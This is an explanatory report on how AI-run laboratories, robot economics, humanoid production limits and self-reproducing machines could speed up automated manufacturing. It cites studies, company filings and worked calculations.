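AI would trigger this link if it greatly shortened the time from the start of a chip's design to volume production. Faster design alone has a limited effect. Suppose a new processor takes 18 months to design, 12 months to make, test and correct the first samples, and six months to reach full production. If AI halved the design time, the total would fall from 36 months to 27, and even with instant design the remaining steps would take 18 months.

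The later stages can delay a chip. Nvidia announced its Blackwell processor in March 2024, then had to correct a flaw that lowered its yield, and shipped it in volume only around the end of the year. An AI system that caught such flaws before production could save more time than one that only drew the layout faster.

A chipmaker could measure how long it takes from fixing a chip's specification to the first month a factory delivers the planned number of working chips. The trigger would be met if that time halved, compared with earlier chips of similar complexity, in two successive generations at two or more companies. Release dates are a poor substitute because a company can launch a chip every year by overlapping three-year projects.

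As of December 2026, chip companies rarely publish when they begin a design, so no good public data series exists for this measure. The closest guide is Davidson and colleagues' estimate that adapting the factories would take months and replacing the existing stock of chips would take up to a year. AlphaEvolve's circuit and OpenAI's smaller components saved effort in design, the part of the schedule that AI can already affect without changing the manufacturing process.

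## Laboratories run by AI and robots

AI can work on a chip's layout in software, but engineers have to test a new manufacturing process on real wafers, powders or liquids. AI can now produce ideas much faster than anyone can test them. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a list of about 380,000 crystals that its GNoME model predicted to be stable. A robotic laboratory in Berkeley made 352 samples in 53 days. At that rate, it would need more than 150 years to try each crystal once.

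Predicting a material also does not show how to make it. Bassen, Stiles and colleagues (2026) say in *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* that discovery has lagged behind prediction because it is hard to plan a series of reactions that reliably produces a new material. Automated laboratories are meant to close this gap. Software chooses an experiment, robots carry out most of it, and the software uses the result to help choose the next one.

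### One cycle

*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes the Berkeley laboratory's search for solids that lithium ions can move through, for use in batteries. Many of the candidates react with traces of water, so the robots work in a sealed box filled with nitrogen. Each cycle has five steps.

1. **Choose.** Software built on OpenAI's GPT-5 reads the earlier results and proposes a mixture of metal chlorides.
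2. **Prepare.** Robots weigh out the powders in about 19 minutes and mix them in 20.
3. **Run.** A furnace heats the mixture for an average of 21 hours.
4. **Measure.** Robots take 37 minutes to grind the product and prepare it for X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals by how they scatter X-rays. A person then seals the sample for the X-ray machine. Another instrument, also partly manual, measures how well ions move through the powder.
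5. **Update.** The results go into the dataset, and the software chooses again.

People designed the first 77 samples and 12 later ones, and the AI designed the other 263. A sample counted as a success if it conducted ions well and consisted mostly of the intended crystal. None of the first 77 succeeded. The AI had one success in its first 75 samples and four in its last 75, which Fei and colleagues present as a fourfold improvement. But even if the AI's success rate had never changed, at least four of those five successes would fall in the last 75 samples by chance about 18% of the time.

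One of the best samples shows more clearly what the AI contributed. An early mixture of lithium, manganese, scandium and chlorine conducted poorly after heating at 450°C. The software identified an incomplete reaction as a possible cause and raised the temperature in steps to 550°C. A nearly identical mixture then conducted three times as well.

### Choosing the next experiment

Many automated laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict the outcome of each possible experiment and to estimate how far off the prediction might be. One common rule then picks the experiment with the highest

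score = predicted result + *k* × uncertainty,

where a larger *k* favours less explored conditions. Suppose a chemist wants the furnace temperature with the highest yield, and *k* is 1.

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400°C | 60% | 2 | 62 |
| 450°C | 57% | 10 | 67 |
| 500°C | 40% | 15 | 55 |

The rule picks 450°C, although 400°C has the higher predicted yield, because the yield at 450°C might turn out to be much higher. If it is only 50%, the model's prediction for 450°C falls and becomes less uncertain, and the rule probably picks 400°C next.

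Bayesian optimisation searches only the ingredients and ranges that people have given it. A language-model agent can also draw on published chemistry, suggest an ingredient that nobody listed, and explain why it might help. But such agents may not learn from experimental results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu) found that open-source language models performed just as well when given randomly shuffled results instead of the real ones, and that classical methods consistently beat the models.

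*Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (2026) tested five newer reasoning models on two benchmark problems. Combining the models with Bayesian optimisation worked better than Bayesian optimisation alone, especially early in a search, when there are few results to learn from. The Berkeley laboratory switched to such a combination after its 289th sample. Bayesian optimisation produced a list of 40 promising mixtures, and GPT-5 chose among them and sometimes adjusted them.

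### Experiments ordered over a network

A cloud laboratory lets customers order experiments as code. Robots run the experiments and the data come back over the network, so many customers can share expensive equipment, as they share processors in cloud computing. Carnegie Mellon University planned one with $50 million of equipment, run by a mix of people and robots, according to an interview in Scientific American. Laboratory equipment is harder to share than processors, however, because somebody has to supply the materials and waiting for a busy instrument can disrupt an experiment's timing. At the Boston cloud laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, reactions meant to last 20 hours sometimes ran for up to 30 when demand was high.

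OpenAI connected GPT-5 to that laboratory to make proteins more cheaply, as Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The experiment used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid containing machinery extracted from cells, without growing living cells for each protein. GPT-5 designed mixtures for plates of 384 tiny wells, and a program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then mixed 20 microlitres in each well, left the plates to react, and measured how much of a green fluorescent protein each mixture had made.

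The system tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months, and about 36,000 in the whole project. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

GPT-5 accounted for only part of that saving. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the previous record recipe, and the new recipes used less of both because the laboratory's standard procedure set lower amounts. GPT-5 chose the other ingredients, which helped to raise the yield even with less extract and DNA. It suggested adding more than 20 ingredients to the list, and several ended up in the best recipes.

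The biggest jump came in the fourth round, after people had improved the extract and the DNA and given GPT-5 internet access, analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. Because these changes came together, the experiment can't show how much each one helped. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people had to improve the procedures and handle the ingredients, and that the savings apply to one protein in one system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, they detected nine.

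### The A-Lab dispute

Identifying an unknown solid is much harder than measuring fluorescence, and that difficulty led to a long dispute over the A-Lab, an earlier laboratory from the same Berkeley group. The original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. According to Chemistry World, the laboratory ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days.

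Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and other chemists challenged the measurements and argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the compounds was new. In the predicted structures, each metal had its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real solids, two metals often share the same positions at random, and the two arrangements can produce similar X-ray patterns. A compound identified as new and ordered might therefore be a known, disordered one. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had.

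Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later reanalysed the data by hand. Their *Author Correction* removed one compound that had been included in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. They confirmed 36 and found the other four inconclusive, so the corrected total is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. The corrected paper is good evidence that a robot can work out how to make a chosen compound, but it no longer shows that the A-Lab discovered dozens of unknown compounds.

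The group's newer laboratory can handle materials that air would destroy, and it measures a useful property as well as the crystal structure. But Fei and colleagues report that the AI often attributed its results to the arrangement of the metal atoms, which the laboratory had no instrument to check. This arrangement was also the main problem in 2023.

### How to judge an automated laboratory

The most common measure of how well software chooses experiments is the acceleration factor:

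acceleration factor = experiments needed by the baseline method / experiments needed by the software.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found published acceleration factors from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. An acceleration factor is how many times more experiments a baseline method needs than the self-driving lab to reach the same result. The baseline was usually choosing experiments at random. With random choices, it takes 69 experiments to have an even chance of hitting the best 1% of conditions, since 0.99^69 is about 0.5. An acceleration factor of 6 would reduce that to about 12.

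Chemists are a tougher baseline than random selection. In one comparison that Adesiji and colleagues describe, 50 chemists and a Bayesian optimiser tried to raise the yield of the same reaction, using results from experiments already done. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the 15th, the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. In a simpler problem with only the temperature to adjust, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the optimiser needed ten.

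Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* reports that a platform called PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials glow more brightly. It could work this quickly because each reaction took place in a small flowing droplet.

Automated laboratories often run without human help for much less time than their design suggests. The system in *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) took 44 minutes per sample and could in theory run for 15 days, making about 500 samples, before its waste container filled up. It actually made seven samples without help, which is about five hours' work, and 56 with help. The A-Lab runs overnight, but when a rack jams or a sample spills, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely (Sisson, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*,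 2026).

Longer runs are possible. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that stored digital data in DNA and read it back correctly after 11,382 hardware operations. A machine has to fail less than once in about 16,000 operations to have an even chance of completing that many without a failure.

Sisson reports that the A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the pace of a human researcher, but that figure doesn't measure how many of its findings are confirmed. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that leaving set-up time or human labour out of the calculation can make a laboratory look faster even while it produces fewer confirmed findings for the same resources.

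### The limit set by reaction time

Robots can speed up the handling of samples, but the reaction takes as long as the chemistry requires. If handling takes up a share *h* of each cycle and robots do it *s* times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *h* + *h*/*s*).

Suppose a cycle takes ten hours, with eight hours of handling by people and two of reaction. Robots that work ten times as fast as people would cut it to 2.8 hours, making it 3.6 times as fast. Removing all the handling would still leave the two hours of reaction, so the cycle could become at most five times as fast.

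The Berkeley laboratory already works almost as fast as its furnaces allow. Each sample takes 76 minutes of robot work and 21 hours in a furnace, so even if the robots worked instantly, the cycle would be only about 6% shorter, not counting the manual measurements. The Ginkgo experiment could have been sped up much more. It took six months, but its six rounds of 20-hour reactions would take five days if all the plates in each round reacted at the same time.

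A laboratory can also run reactions side by side. The Berkeley furnaces hold 12 samples in total, enough for about 14 a day. But the software has to choose all the samples in a batch before getting any results, so it learns less from 12 samples run together than from 12 run one after another. Some tests can't be shortened much. Engineers can use heat to speed up a coating's ageing when checking that it lasts ten years outdoors, but the heat may cause damage that would never occur in normal use.

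### From a well to a factory

Preparing samples often causes problems, even at small scale. In the first round of the Ginkgo experiment, repeats of the same mixture could differ by more than 40%. The robots couldn't dispense some concentrated ingredients accurately, and others tended to form solid particles in the liquid. People had to dilute or reformulate these ingredients before the typical variation fell to 17%. Equipment and supplies also limit what an AI can try. GPT-5 suggested several enzymes that might have lowered the cost further, but the team couldn't buy most of them.

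A recipe that works in the laboratory may still fail in a factory. The cheapest of the Ginkgo recipes made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in two-millilitre tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid there. The recipe with the highest yield in the wells ranked fifth of six in the tubes. A 1,000-litre factory tank holds 50 million times as much as one 20-microlitre reaction, and if it had the same shape, each litre would have about 370 times less surface through which to take in oxygen or lose heat. Engineers compensate with stirring, pumped air and cooling, which they have to test at larger and larger scales.

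### The trigger: production processes from automated laboratories

This link would take effect when automated laboratories develop production processes as well as candidate materials. A new magnet or battery material can't help build more robots until a factory can make it by the tonne. If laboratories could also work out the temperatures, timings and equipment settings for a factory, manufacturers could much sooner use new materials and cheaper methods in the machines that make other machines.

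To measure this, companies could ask an automated laboratory and an experienced team of engineers to develop production processes for the same ten products. Each process would have to meet agreed targets for quality and cost in a working factory. The trigger would be met if the laboratory succeeded at least as often as the engineers in half the time, counting every hour of human help, and if the factory's results matched the laboratory's. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* proposes a suitable test for moving work between laboratories. Researchers set the largest acceptable difference in advance, and the whole margin of error has to fall within that limit. If the limit were two percentage points of yield, a measured difference of 0.5 points would pass with a margin of error of plus or minus one point, but fail with a margin of plus or minus three.

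As of December 2026, the closest published results improve a process, but only at laboratory scale. The Ginkgo recipes are one example. Adesiji and colleagues describe another, a system that adjusted a method for making perovskite solar cells in open air. In 85 trials, it found four times as many high-performing films as trials spread evenly across the possible settings.

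## From a useful robot to millions of them

A cheaper way to make magnets or gears speeds up robot production only if customers want the robots. Most companies would decide whether to buy a robot by comparing its cost with the value of its work.

### When a robot pays for itself

The payback time is how long a machine takes to earn back its price:

payback time in years = price / (yearly value of the work − yearly running costs).

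Binder gives one of the shortest payback estimates. A $30,000 robot that does $30 worth of work an hour without stopping earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Including the $14,000 of computing that Binder expects each robot to need raises the payback time to about two months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, starts from a price of about $100,000. With work worth $240,000 a year, that robot pays for itself in five months.

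These sums leave out repairs, electricity and supervision, and they are for a robot that works as fast as a person. Epoch AI finds that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, although working 20 hours a day makes up for part of the difference. In a worked example, the newsletter General Robots estimates that operating a robot costs $26,000 a year in total, including supervision. The table values a person's work at $30 an hour and subtracts that $26,000 in every row except the first.

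| Robot's speed | Hours a day | Value of work per year | Payback at $30,000 | Payback at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person, no running costs | 24 | $262,800 | 6 weeks | 5 months |
| Half | 16 | $87,600 | 6 months | 19 months |
| One third | 20 | $73,000 | 8 months | 26 months |
| One tenth | 20 | $21,900 | Never | Never |

If the cheaper robot works at half human speed for 16 hours a day, it takes about four times as long to pay for itself as in Binder's estimate, but it is still an attractive purchase. At a tenth of human speed, its work is worth less than its running costs, so a company would lose money even if the robot were free.

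The $100,000 column is closer to current prices. UBTECH, a large Chinese maker, took in 590.3 million yuan from 921 full-size humanoids and related services in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). That is about 641,000 yuan, or $96,000, per robot. The table also assumes the robot succeeds at its task, but UBTECH's robots succeeded 75% of the time at loading and unloading in the laboratory.

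A small improvement can make many jobs worth automating at once. Suppose companies want a $30,000 robot to pay for itself within two years. It then has to earn $15,000 a year towards its price and $26,000 for its running costs, or about $7 an hour if it works 16 hours a day. At 30% of human speed, it is worth buying only for jobs where a person costs at least $23.40 an hour. At 40%, the minimum falls to about $17.60. If a region has 1,000 manual jobs that cost more than $24 an hour and 9,000 that cost between $18 and $23, the faster robot is worth buying for 10,000 jobs instead of 1,000.

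Companies wouldn't fill all those jobs with robots immediately, and real wages vary more than in this example. As the number of robots grew, the price of their work would also fall, so later buyers would have longer payback times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that until then, such high returns would attract so much outside investment that the number of robots would depend mainly on how fast factories could build them.

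### How costs fall with volume

The price is likely to fall as production grows. In many industries, the cost of a product has fallen by a fairly steady percentage with each doubling of the total number made. This pattern is called a learning curve, or Wright's law:

cost = starting cost × (1 − *d*)^*n*,

where *d* is the fall in cost per doubling and *n* is the number of doublings. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes a fall of 20% per doubling, as with solar energy, and a starting cost of $100,000. If production rises a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings, the cost falls to about $10,700. The half-speed robot in the table would then pay for itself in two months. (Todd works with yearly production rather than the total ever made, but the two rise roughly in step when growth is exponential.)

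The result depends heavily on *d*. Todd cites estimates for other industries that range from 5% to 40%. After ten doublings, a $100,000 robot would cost about $60,000 if *d* is 5% and about $600 if *d* is 40%.

Data on robots are too sparse to narrow this range much. UBTECH's revenue per full-size humanoid fell by about 16% between 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number it had sold since the start of 2025 rose from 1,079 to 2,000, almost one doubling. (The 2025 revenue comes from UBTECH's annual results and the unit sales from Zhang (2026), *UBTECH leads world in full-size humanoid robot revenue, sales*.) The 16% fall looks close to Todd's 20%, but it compares only two periods, and the company added new models between them. The revenue also includes services, and a maker can lower its price by accepting less profit even if its costs haven't fallen.

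Four-legged robots have become much cheaper. Chinese makers sell basic ones for about $1,600, over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges. But these are different products from different companies, so the price gap doesn't measure a learning curve.

### How fast production has grown, and could grow

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly manufacturers could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It starts from production in 2025, assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers would run the expansion, and mostly sets aside any help from the robots.

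| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If these trends continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider that extrapolation very speculative, because doubling output is easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and most buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids for research or marketing. They trust the quadruped trend more, since customers use quadrupeds for inspection and security.

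Humanoid output has kept growing quickly since then. AGIBOT (2026), the largest maker, reports that the research company Counterpoint counted over 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and expected more than 50,000 for the whole year. An increase from Epoch's figure of 16,000 in 2025 to 50,000 in 2026 would mean doubling about every seven months. Growth in robotic arm production may also be speeding up. Chinese factories made 635,056 industrial robots between January and July 2026, 28.5% more than a year earlier, according to official statistics in Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc biến robot trở thành công nhân*. But this seven-month total exceeds Epoch's world total for all of 2025, so the official count probably includes machines that Epoch leaves out.

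Denain and Rivière looked at wars to estimate the effect of a sudden rise in demand. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year, before and after each shock.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× |
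| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× |

In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped production now doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. Applying those multipliers raises growth to between 3.2-fold and about fivefold a year, which is a doubling time of five to seven months. Denain and Rivière estimate that after a shock, doubling times would be five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for mature products such as arms and drones.

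These comparisons could be too cautious, because a robot able to replace most manual workers would be worth far more to investors than any product in the table. They could also be too optimistic, because even during the Second World War, when governments could order car factories to make tanks, the US synthetic rubber industry took four years to build.

### Factories and gearboxes

A company can't increase production much until it has somewhere to build the robots. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a company with unlimited money could build a robot factory in six to nine months in China, but would need at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing car factory could cut the Western time to between six and ten months.

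Denain and Rivière estimate the necessary floor space from RoboFab, the American company Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory. Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year there, though it currently makes between 150 and 500. They assume that it could reach 60% of its target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Construction would need around 40,000 workers and running the factories another 40,000 to 120,000, which are large numbers for one industry but small for a major economy.

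The supply of parts is a tighter limit. The world makes billions of cameras, bearings and motion sensors each year, far more than robot makers could use. It makes far fewer precision reducers, the gearboxes that lower a motor's speed and increase its turning force at a robot's joints. The table shows, for each part, how many humanoids robot makers could equip if they bought the entire current supply.

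| Part | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for joints that carry heavy loads | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, often for elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and other tight spaces | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

World production of planetary reducers is about three million, enough for about 500,000 humanoids at six each. Production of cycloidal reducers is about two million, which is also enough for about 500,000 humanoids, at four each. The practical limit is lower because industrial arms and other machines also need reducers. Complex hands could lower it further. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies adopted similar designs, the number of reducers per robot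 could triple. Simple grippers avoid this problem and can already do a lot of useful work.

Reducers should be easier to make in large numbers than computer chips, because their tolerances are much looser and the factories don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect production to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. They think it could grow tenfold to thirtyfold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Companies would need many more machines that can cut and grind accurate gears, so better automated machining would help most here.

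Denain and Rivière then combine these limits in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027. By then, they expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. The table shows how many a year they think factories could be making by the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Ambitious but plausible | Near or beyond the likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
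| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The wartime comparisons alone would suggest 10 to 30 million humanoids. The estimate in the table is lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for reducers, leaving only about two years of production at full speed. To get from 200,000 to between 5 and 10 million in three years, output would have to double every six to eight months, about as fast as it has recently grown from a tiny base.

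Even 10 million robots wouldn't replace most manual workers. A robot that works at half speed for 16 hours a day does as much in a year as about one and a half full-time workers, so 10 million robots would do the work of about 15 million people, and billions of people do physical work. Robot production would have to keep growing well beyond 2030 to replace most of them, and by then robots might be speeding it up.

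### Do robots already build robots?

UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, is an early sign of how far that has gone. It opened on 12 September 2026 with capacity for 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, or one every ten minutes, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). 曹 (2026) reports in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* that UBTECH describes its method as "robots building robots".

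The humanoids in the factory mostly move things. Two of UBTECH's wheeled models stack and unstack pallets, load materials and carry parts alongside human operators, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* explains that specialised machines, robot arms, rotating workstations and human workers still do most of the precision assembly. Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* reports that a finished humanoid contains over 2,000 screws, which robot arms help workers tighten. If the line puts in all those screws itself, it has to tighten more than 200 a minute to finish a robot every ten minutes.

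The humanoids therefore save some labour, but the factory could run without them if people or ordinary forklifts moved the parts. Replacing the remaining assembly workers might not make robots much cheaper either. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people to make 10,000 robots a year, or about 100 hours of labour per robot. At $30 an hour, that labour would cost $3,000, or 3% of a $100,000 price. Robots would have a much larger effect if they also worked for the suppliers that make gearboxes, motors and chips, and for companies much further back in the supply chain.

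At ten minutes each, UBTECH's 10,000 robots a year would take about 1,667 hours to build, or roughly one shift a day. Running around the clock at that pace, the line would make over 52,000. According to Shenzhen Government Online, Leju Robotics, another Chinese company, has a line in Foshan that can also make over 10,000 a year but takes 30 minutes per robot, so it would need at least 5,000 hours. Either UBTECH has a lot of spare capacity or ten minutes is its line's best pace rather than its average.

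At full pace, the factory would finish a robot every ten minutes, but each robot takes much longer to make. 曹 reports that every robot goes through more than four hours of testing, so at least 24 would be in testing at once. The floor area fits Epoch's estimates fairly well. At 14,000 square metres, the factory would make about 0.07 robots per square foot, compared with the 0.09 that Denain and Rivière assumed. But Sözcü points out that 10,000 is a design target, and months of production figures will be needed to tell whether the factory can reach it.

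### Who buys humanoids now

Reports of UBTECH's sales differ because they count different products. For the first half of 2026, Gasgoo gives both 16,123 humanoids and 921 full-size humanoids. UBTECH's filing confirms the smaller number, and Zhang reports that the company counts a robot as full-size only if it is over 160 centimetres tall and is neither a toy nor remote-controlled. The other 15,202 appear to be mostly small robots for education and entertainment. UBTECH earned 32.7 million yuan in revenue from that category, which would be about 2,150 yuan (a little over $300) per robot.

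UBTECH is well short of its plans. In the spring of 2025, its founder, Zhou Jian, said he wanted to make 5,000 to 10,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s UbTech to Make 1,000 Humanoid Robots This Year*. The 2026 filing still gives a yearly production target of 10,000. To sell 10,000 full-size robots in 2026, the company would have to sell about ten times as many in the second half of the year as in the first. It lost 339 million yuan in the first half and has repeatedly sold new shares, so its growth still depends on investors.

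Many of UBTECH's orders are for uses outside factories. Its second-largest order of 2025, as of that November, was for a centre that collects training data and was worth 159 million yuan, according to AAP's *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery* (2025). In November 2026 a chain of car dealerships ordered 400 lifelike humanoids for demonstrations, promotion and customer service, and it plans to help sell and lease them to others (*UBTECH Seals Deal to Supply 400 Bionic Humanoid Robots*, 2026). TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026) reports that the company claimed 11,000 orders for this consumer series before delivering any. UBTECH's filing describes the robots' industrial tasks (moving materials, loading sheet metal and sorting parcels) as "solution validation", which suggests that customers are still testing whether the robots are useful.

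Other makers sell more robots. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, 43% of the world total, and had made 20,000 altogether by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot says its G2 robots do real production work on an electronics line at the Chinese manufacturer Longcheer. Its rival Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of the year, so a robot company can grow without losing money.

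Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that the industry had moved from demonstrations and government-backed pilots to lasting commercial use. But he included tourism, research and education among those uses. Total shipments can't show how many robots do factory work, because they include robots that greet visitors as well as those that assemble phones.

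### When robots might outnumber people

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) look much further ahead in *When will androids outnumber humans?* They count only general-purpose humanoids, excluding robot arms, vehicles and software. They start with about 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and assume a billion in 2050, a figure from the bank Morgan Stanley. For the years between, they assume growth follows the same curve as Morgan Stanley's forecast for the United States.

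If the fitted curve continued after 2050, there would be 3.96 billion humanoids in 2100, compared with 10.2 billion people. For humanoids to match the human population by 2050, their number would have to grow by 73.5% a year for 25 years. Humanoid output is growing faster than that now, but few industries keep growing that fast once they are large. More robots would also wear out each year as the stock grew. If a robot lasts ten years, a billion robots need 100 million replacements a year, ten times the upper end of Epoch's plausible range for 2030.

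The model assumes the forecast of a billion rather than deriving it, so a good fit to the curve is not evidence that the forecast will come true. Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge this. Their more useful result is a threshold for a second source of growth they add to the model, in which working robots help make new ones. As in the earlier example of machines that make machines, this growth sustains itself only if robots make new ones faster than existing ones wear out, but in this model each robot's productivity can also change as the stock grows.

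If robots last ten years and their productivity stays constant, each would have to contribute 0.13 new robots a year from 2050 for humanoids to match the human population by 2100. Every 100 robots would then contribute 13 a year, ten of which would replace worn-out ones. This assumes that human-run factories also keep making robots. Across 4,096 combinations of assumptions, the required rate was mostly between 0.095 and 0.34, with a median of about 0.18. It depended mainly on how long robots last, when they start making other robots and how their productivity changes, and much less on how many existed in 2025.

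No data yet exist for estimating the real contribution per robot. The model also uses a single number for mining, chipmaking, assembly and every other step, but robots that could do only some of these steps would still depend on people for the rest.

### The trigger: repeat orders for productive work

This link would take effect once customers regularly ordered more humanoids because the first ones had paid for themselves. Those orders would raise production, which would lower costs and make robots worth buying for more jobs. The loop would reach its tipping point when income from useful work could fund the industry's growth without subsidies or continual new investment. First orders are weaker evidence than repeat orders, since a company may buy a few robots to experiment, train models or attract visitors. A maker's profits aren't sufficient evidence either, because they can come from laboratories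 and exhibitions.

To measure this, makers could let an auditor sort each year's sales by customer and use. An order would count if the customer had already used the same maker's robots for at least 12 months in paid production, logistics or service work, and was buying more for that kind of work without a subsidy. Robots for research, data collection, promotion or resale would not count. The trigger would be met when robots from such orders made up more than half of the humanoids sold worldwide two years in a row.

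As of December 2026, the large makers publish shipments and revenue but not this share. The nearest evidence is from April, when Denain and Rivière judged that most humanoids couldn't yet do much useful work and that most demand came from research and marketing. AgiBot's robots at Longcheer do the right kind of work, so a large follow-up order from that factory would be a better sign than another record for total shipments.

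## When machines can make all the machines they need

Even a robot industry with plenty of repeat orders would depend on outside factories for its chips, bearings and motors. UBTECH's humanoids help build humanoids, but they mostly carry parts that arrive finished. The significance of machines building machines therefore depends on what they start with. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, describes an extreme case in which reproduction is very simple because a robot only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot.

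### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out the logic of a self-reproducing machine. Such a machine needs instructions for building itself. If the instructions are part of the machine, they seem to need a description of themselves, which needs a description of that description, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this problem by using the instructions in two ways. One part of the machine follows them, and another copies them without interpreting them, as a photocopier copies a page.

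Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe the four parts of the design:

- The **constructor** can build any machine from a supply of parts, given the right instructions.
- The **copier** duplicates any set of instructions.
- The **controller** starts the other two in the right order.
- The **instructions** are a tape that describes the constructor, copier and controller, but not the tape itself.

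The controller first starts the copier, which makes two copies of the tape. The controller then starts the constructor, which uses up one copy while building a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it, and the new machine can repeat the cycle.

*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) explains why a self-reproducing machine needs both a constructor and a copier. A constructor given a description of itself can build a second constructor, but the second one has no instructions and can't build another. A copier duplicates instructions but builds nothing.

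Von Neumann proved that the design works in a mathematical world of cells on a grid. He described the physical version only informally, as a machine surrounded by an unlimited supply of loose parts. It picks up a part, checks it against the instructions and throws it back if it is the wrong one. NASA points out that this machine is given its parts, which are already fairly advanced. A real system also has to make the parts and the machines that make them.

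### Why it takes a network

A robot that made everything it needed would have to include the equipment of a mine, a smelter and a chip factory. In *RepRap*, Jones, Haufe and colleagues contrast two models from NASA's work. In one, a single device makes all its own parts, which no device has yet done from raw materials. In the other, a group of machines works together to copy every machine in the group, as a well-equipped machine shop can.

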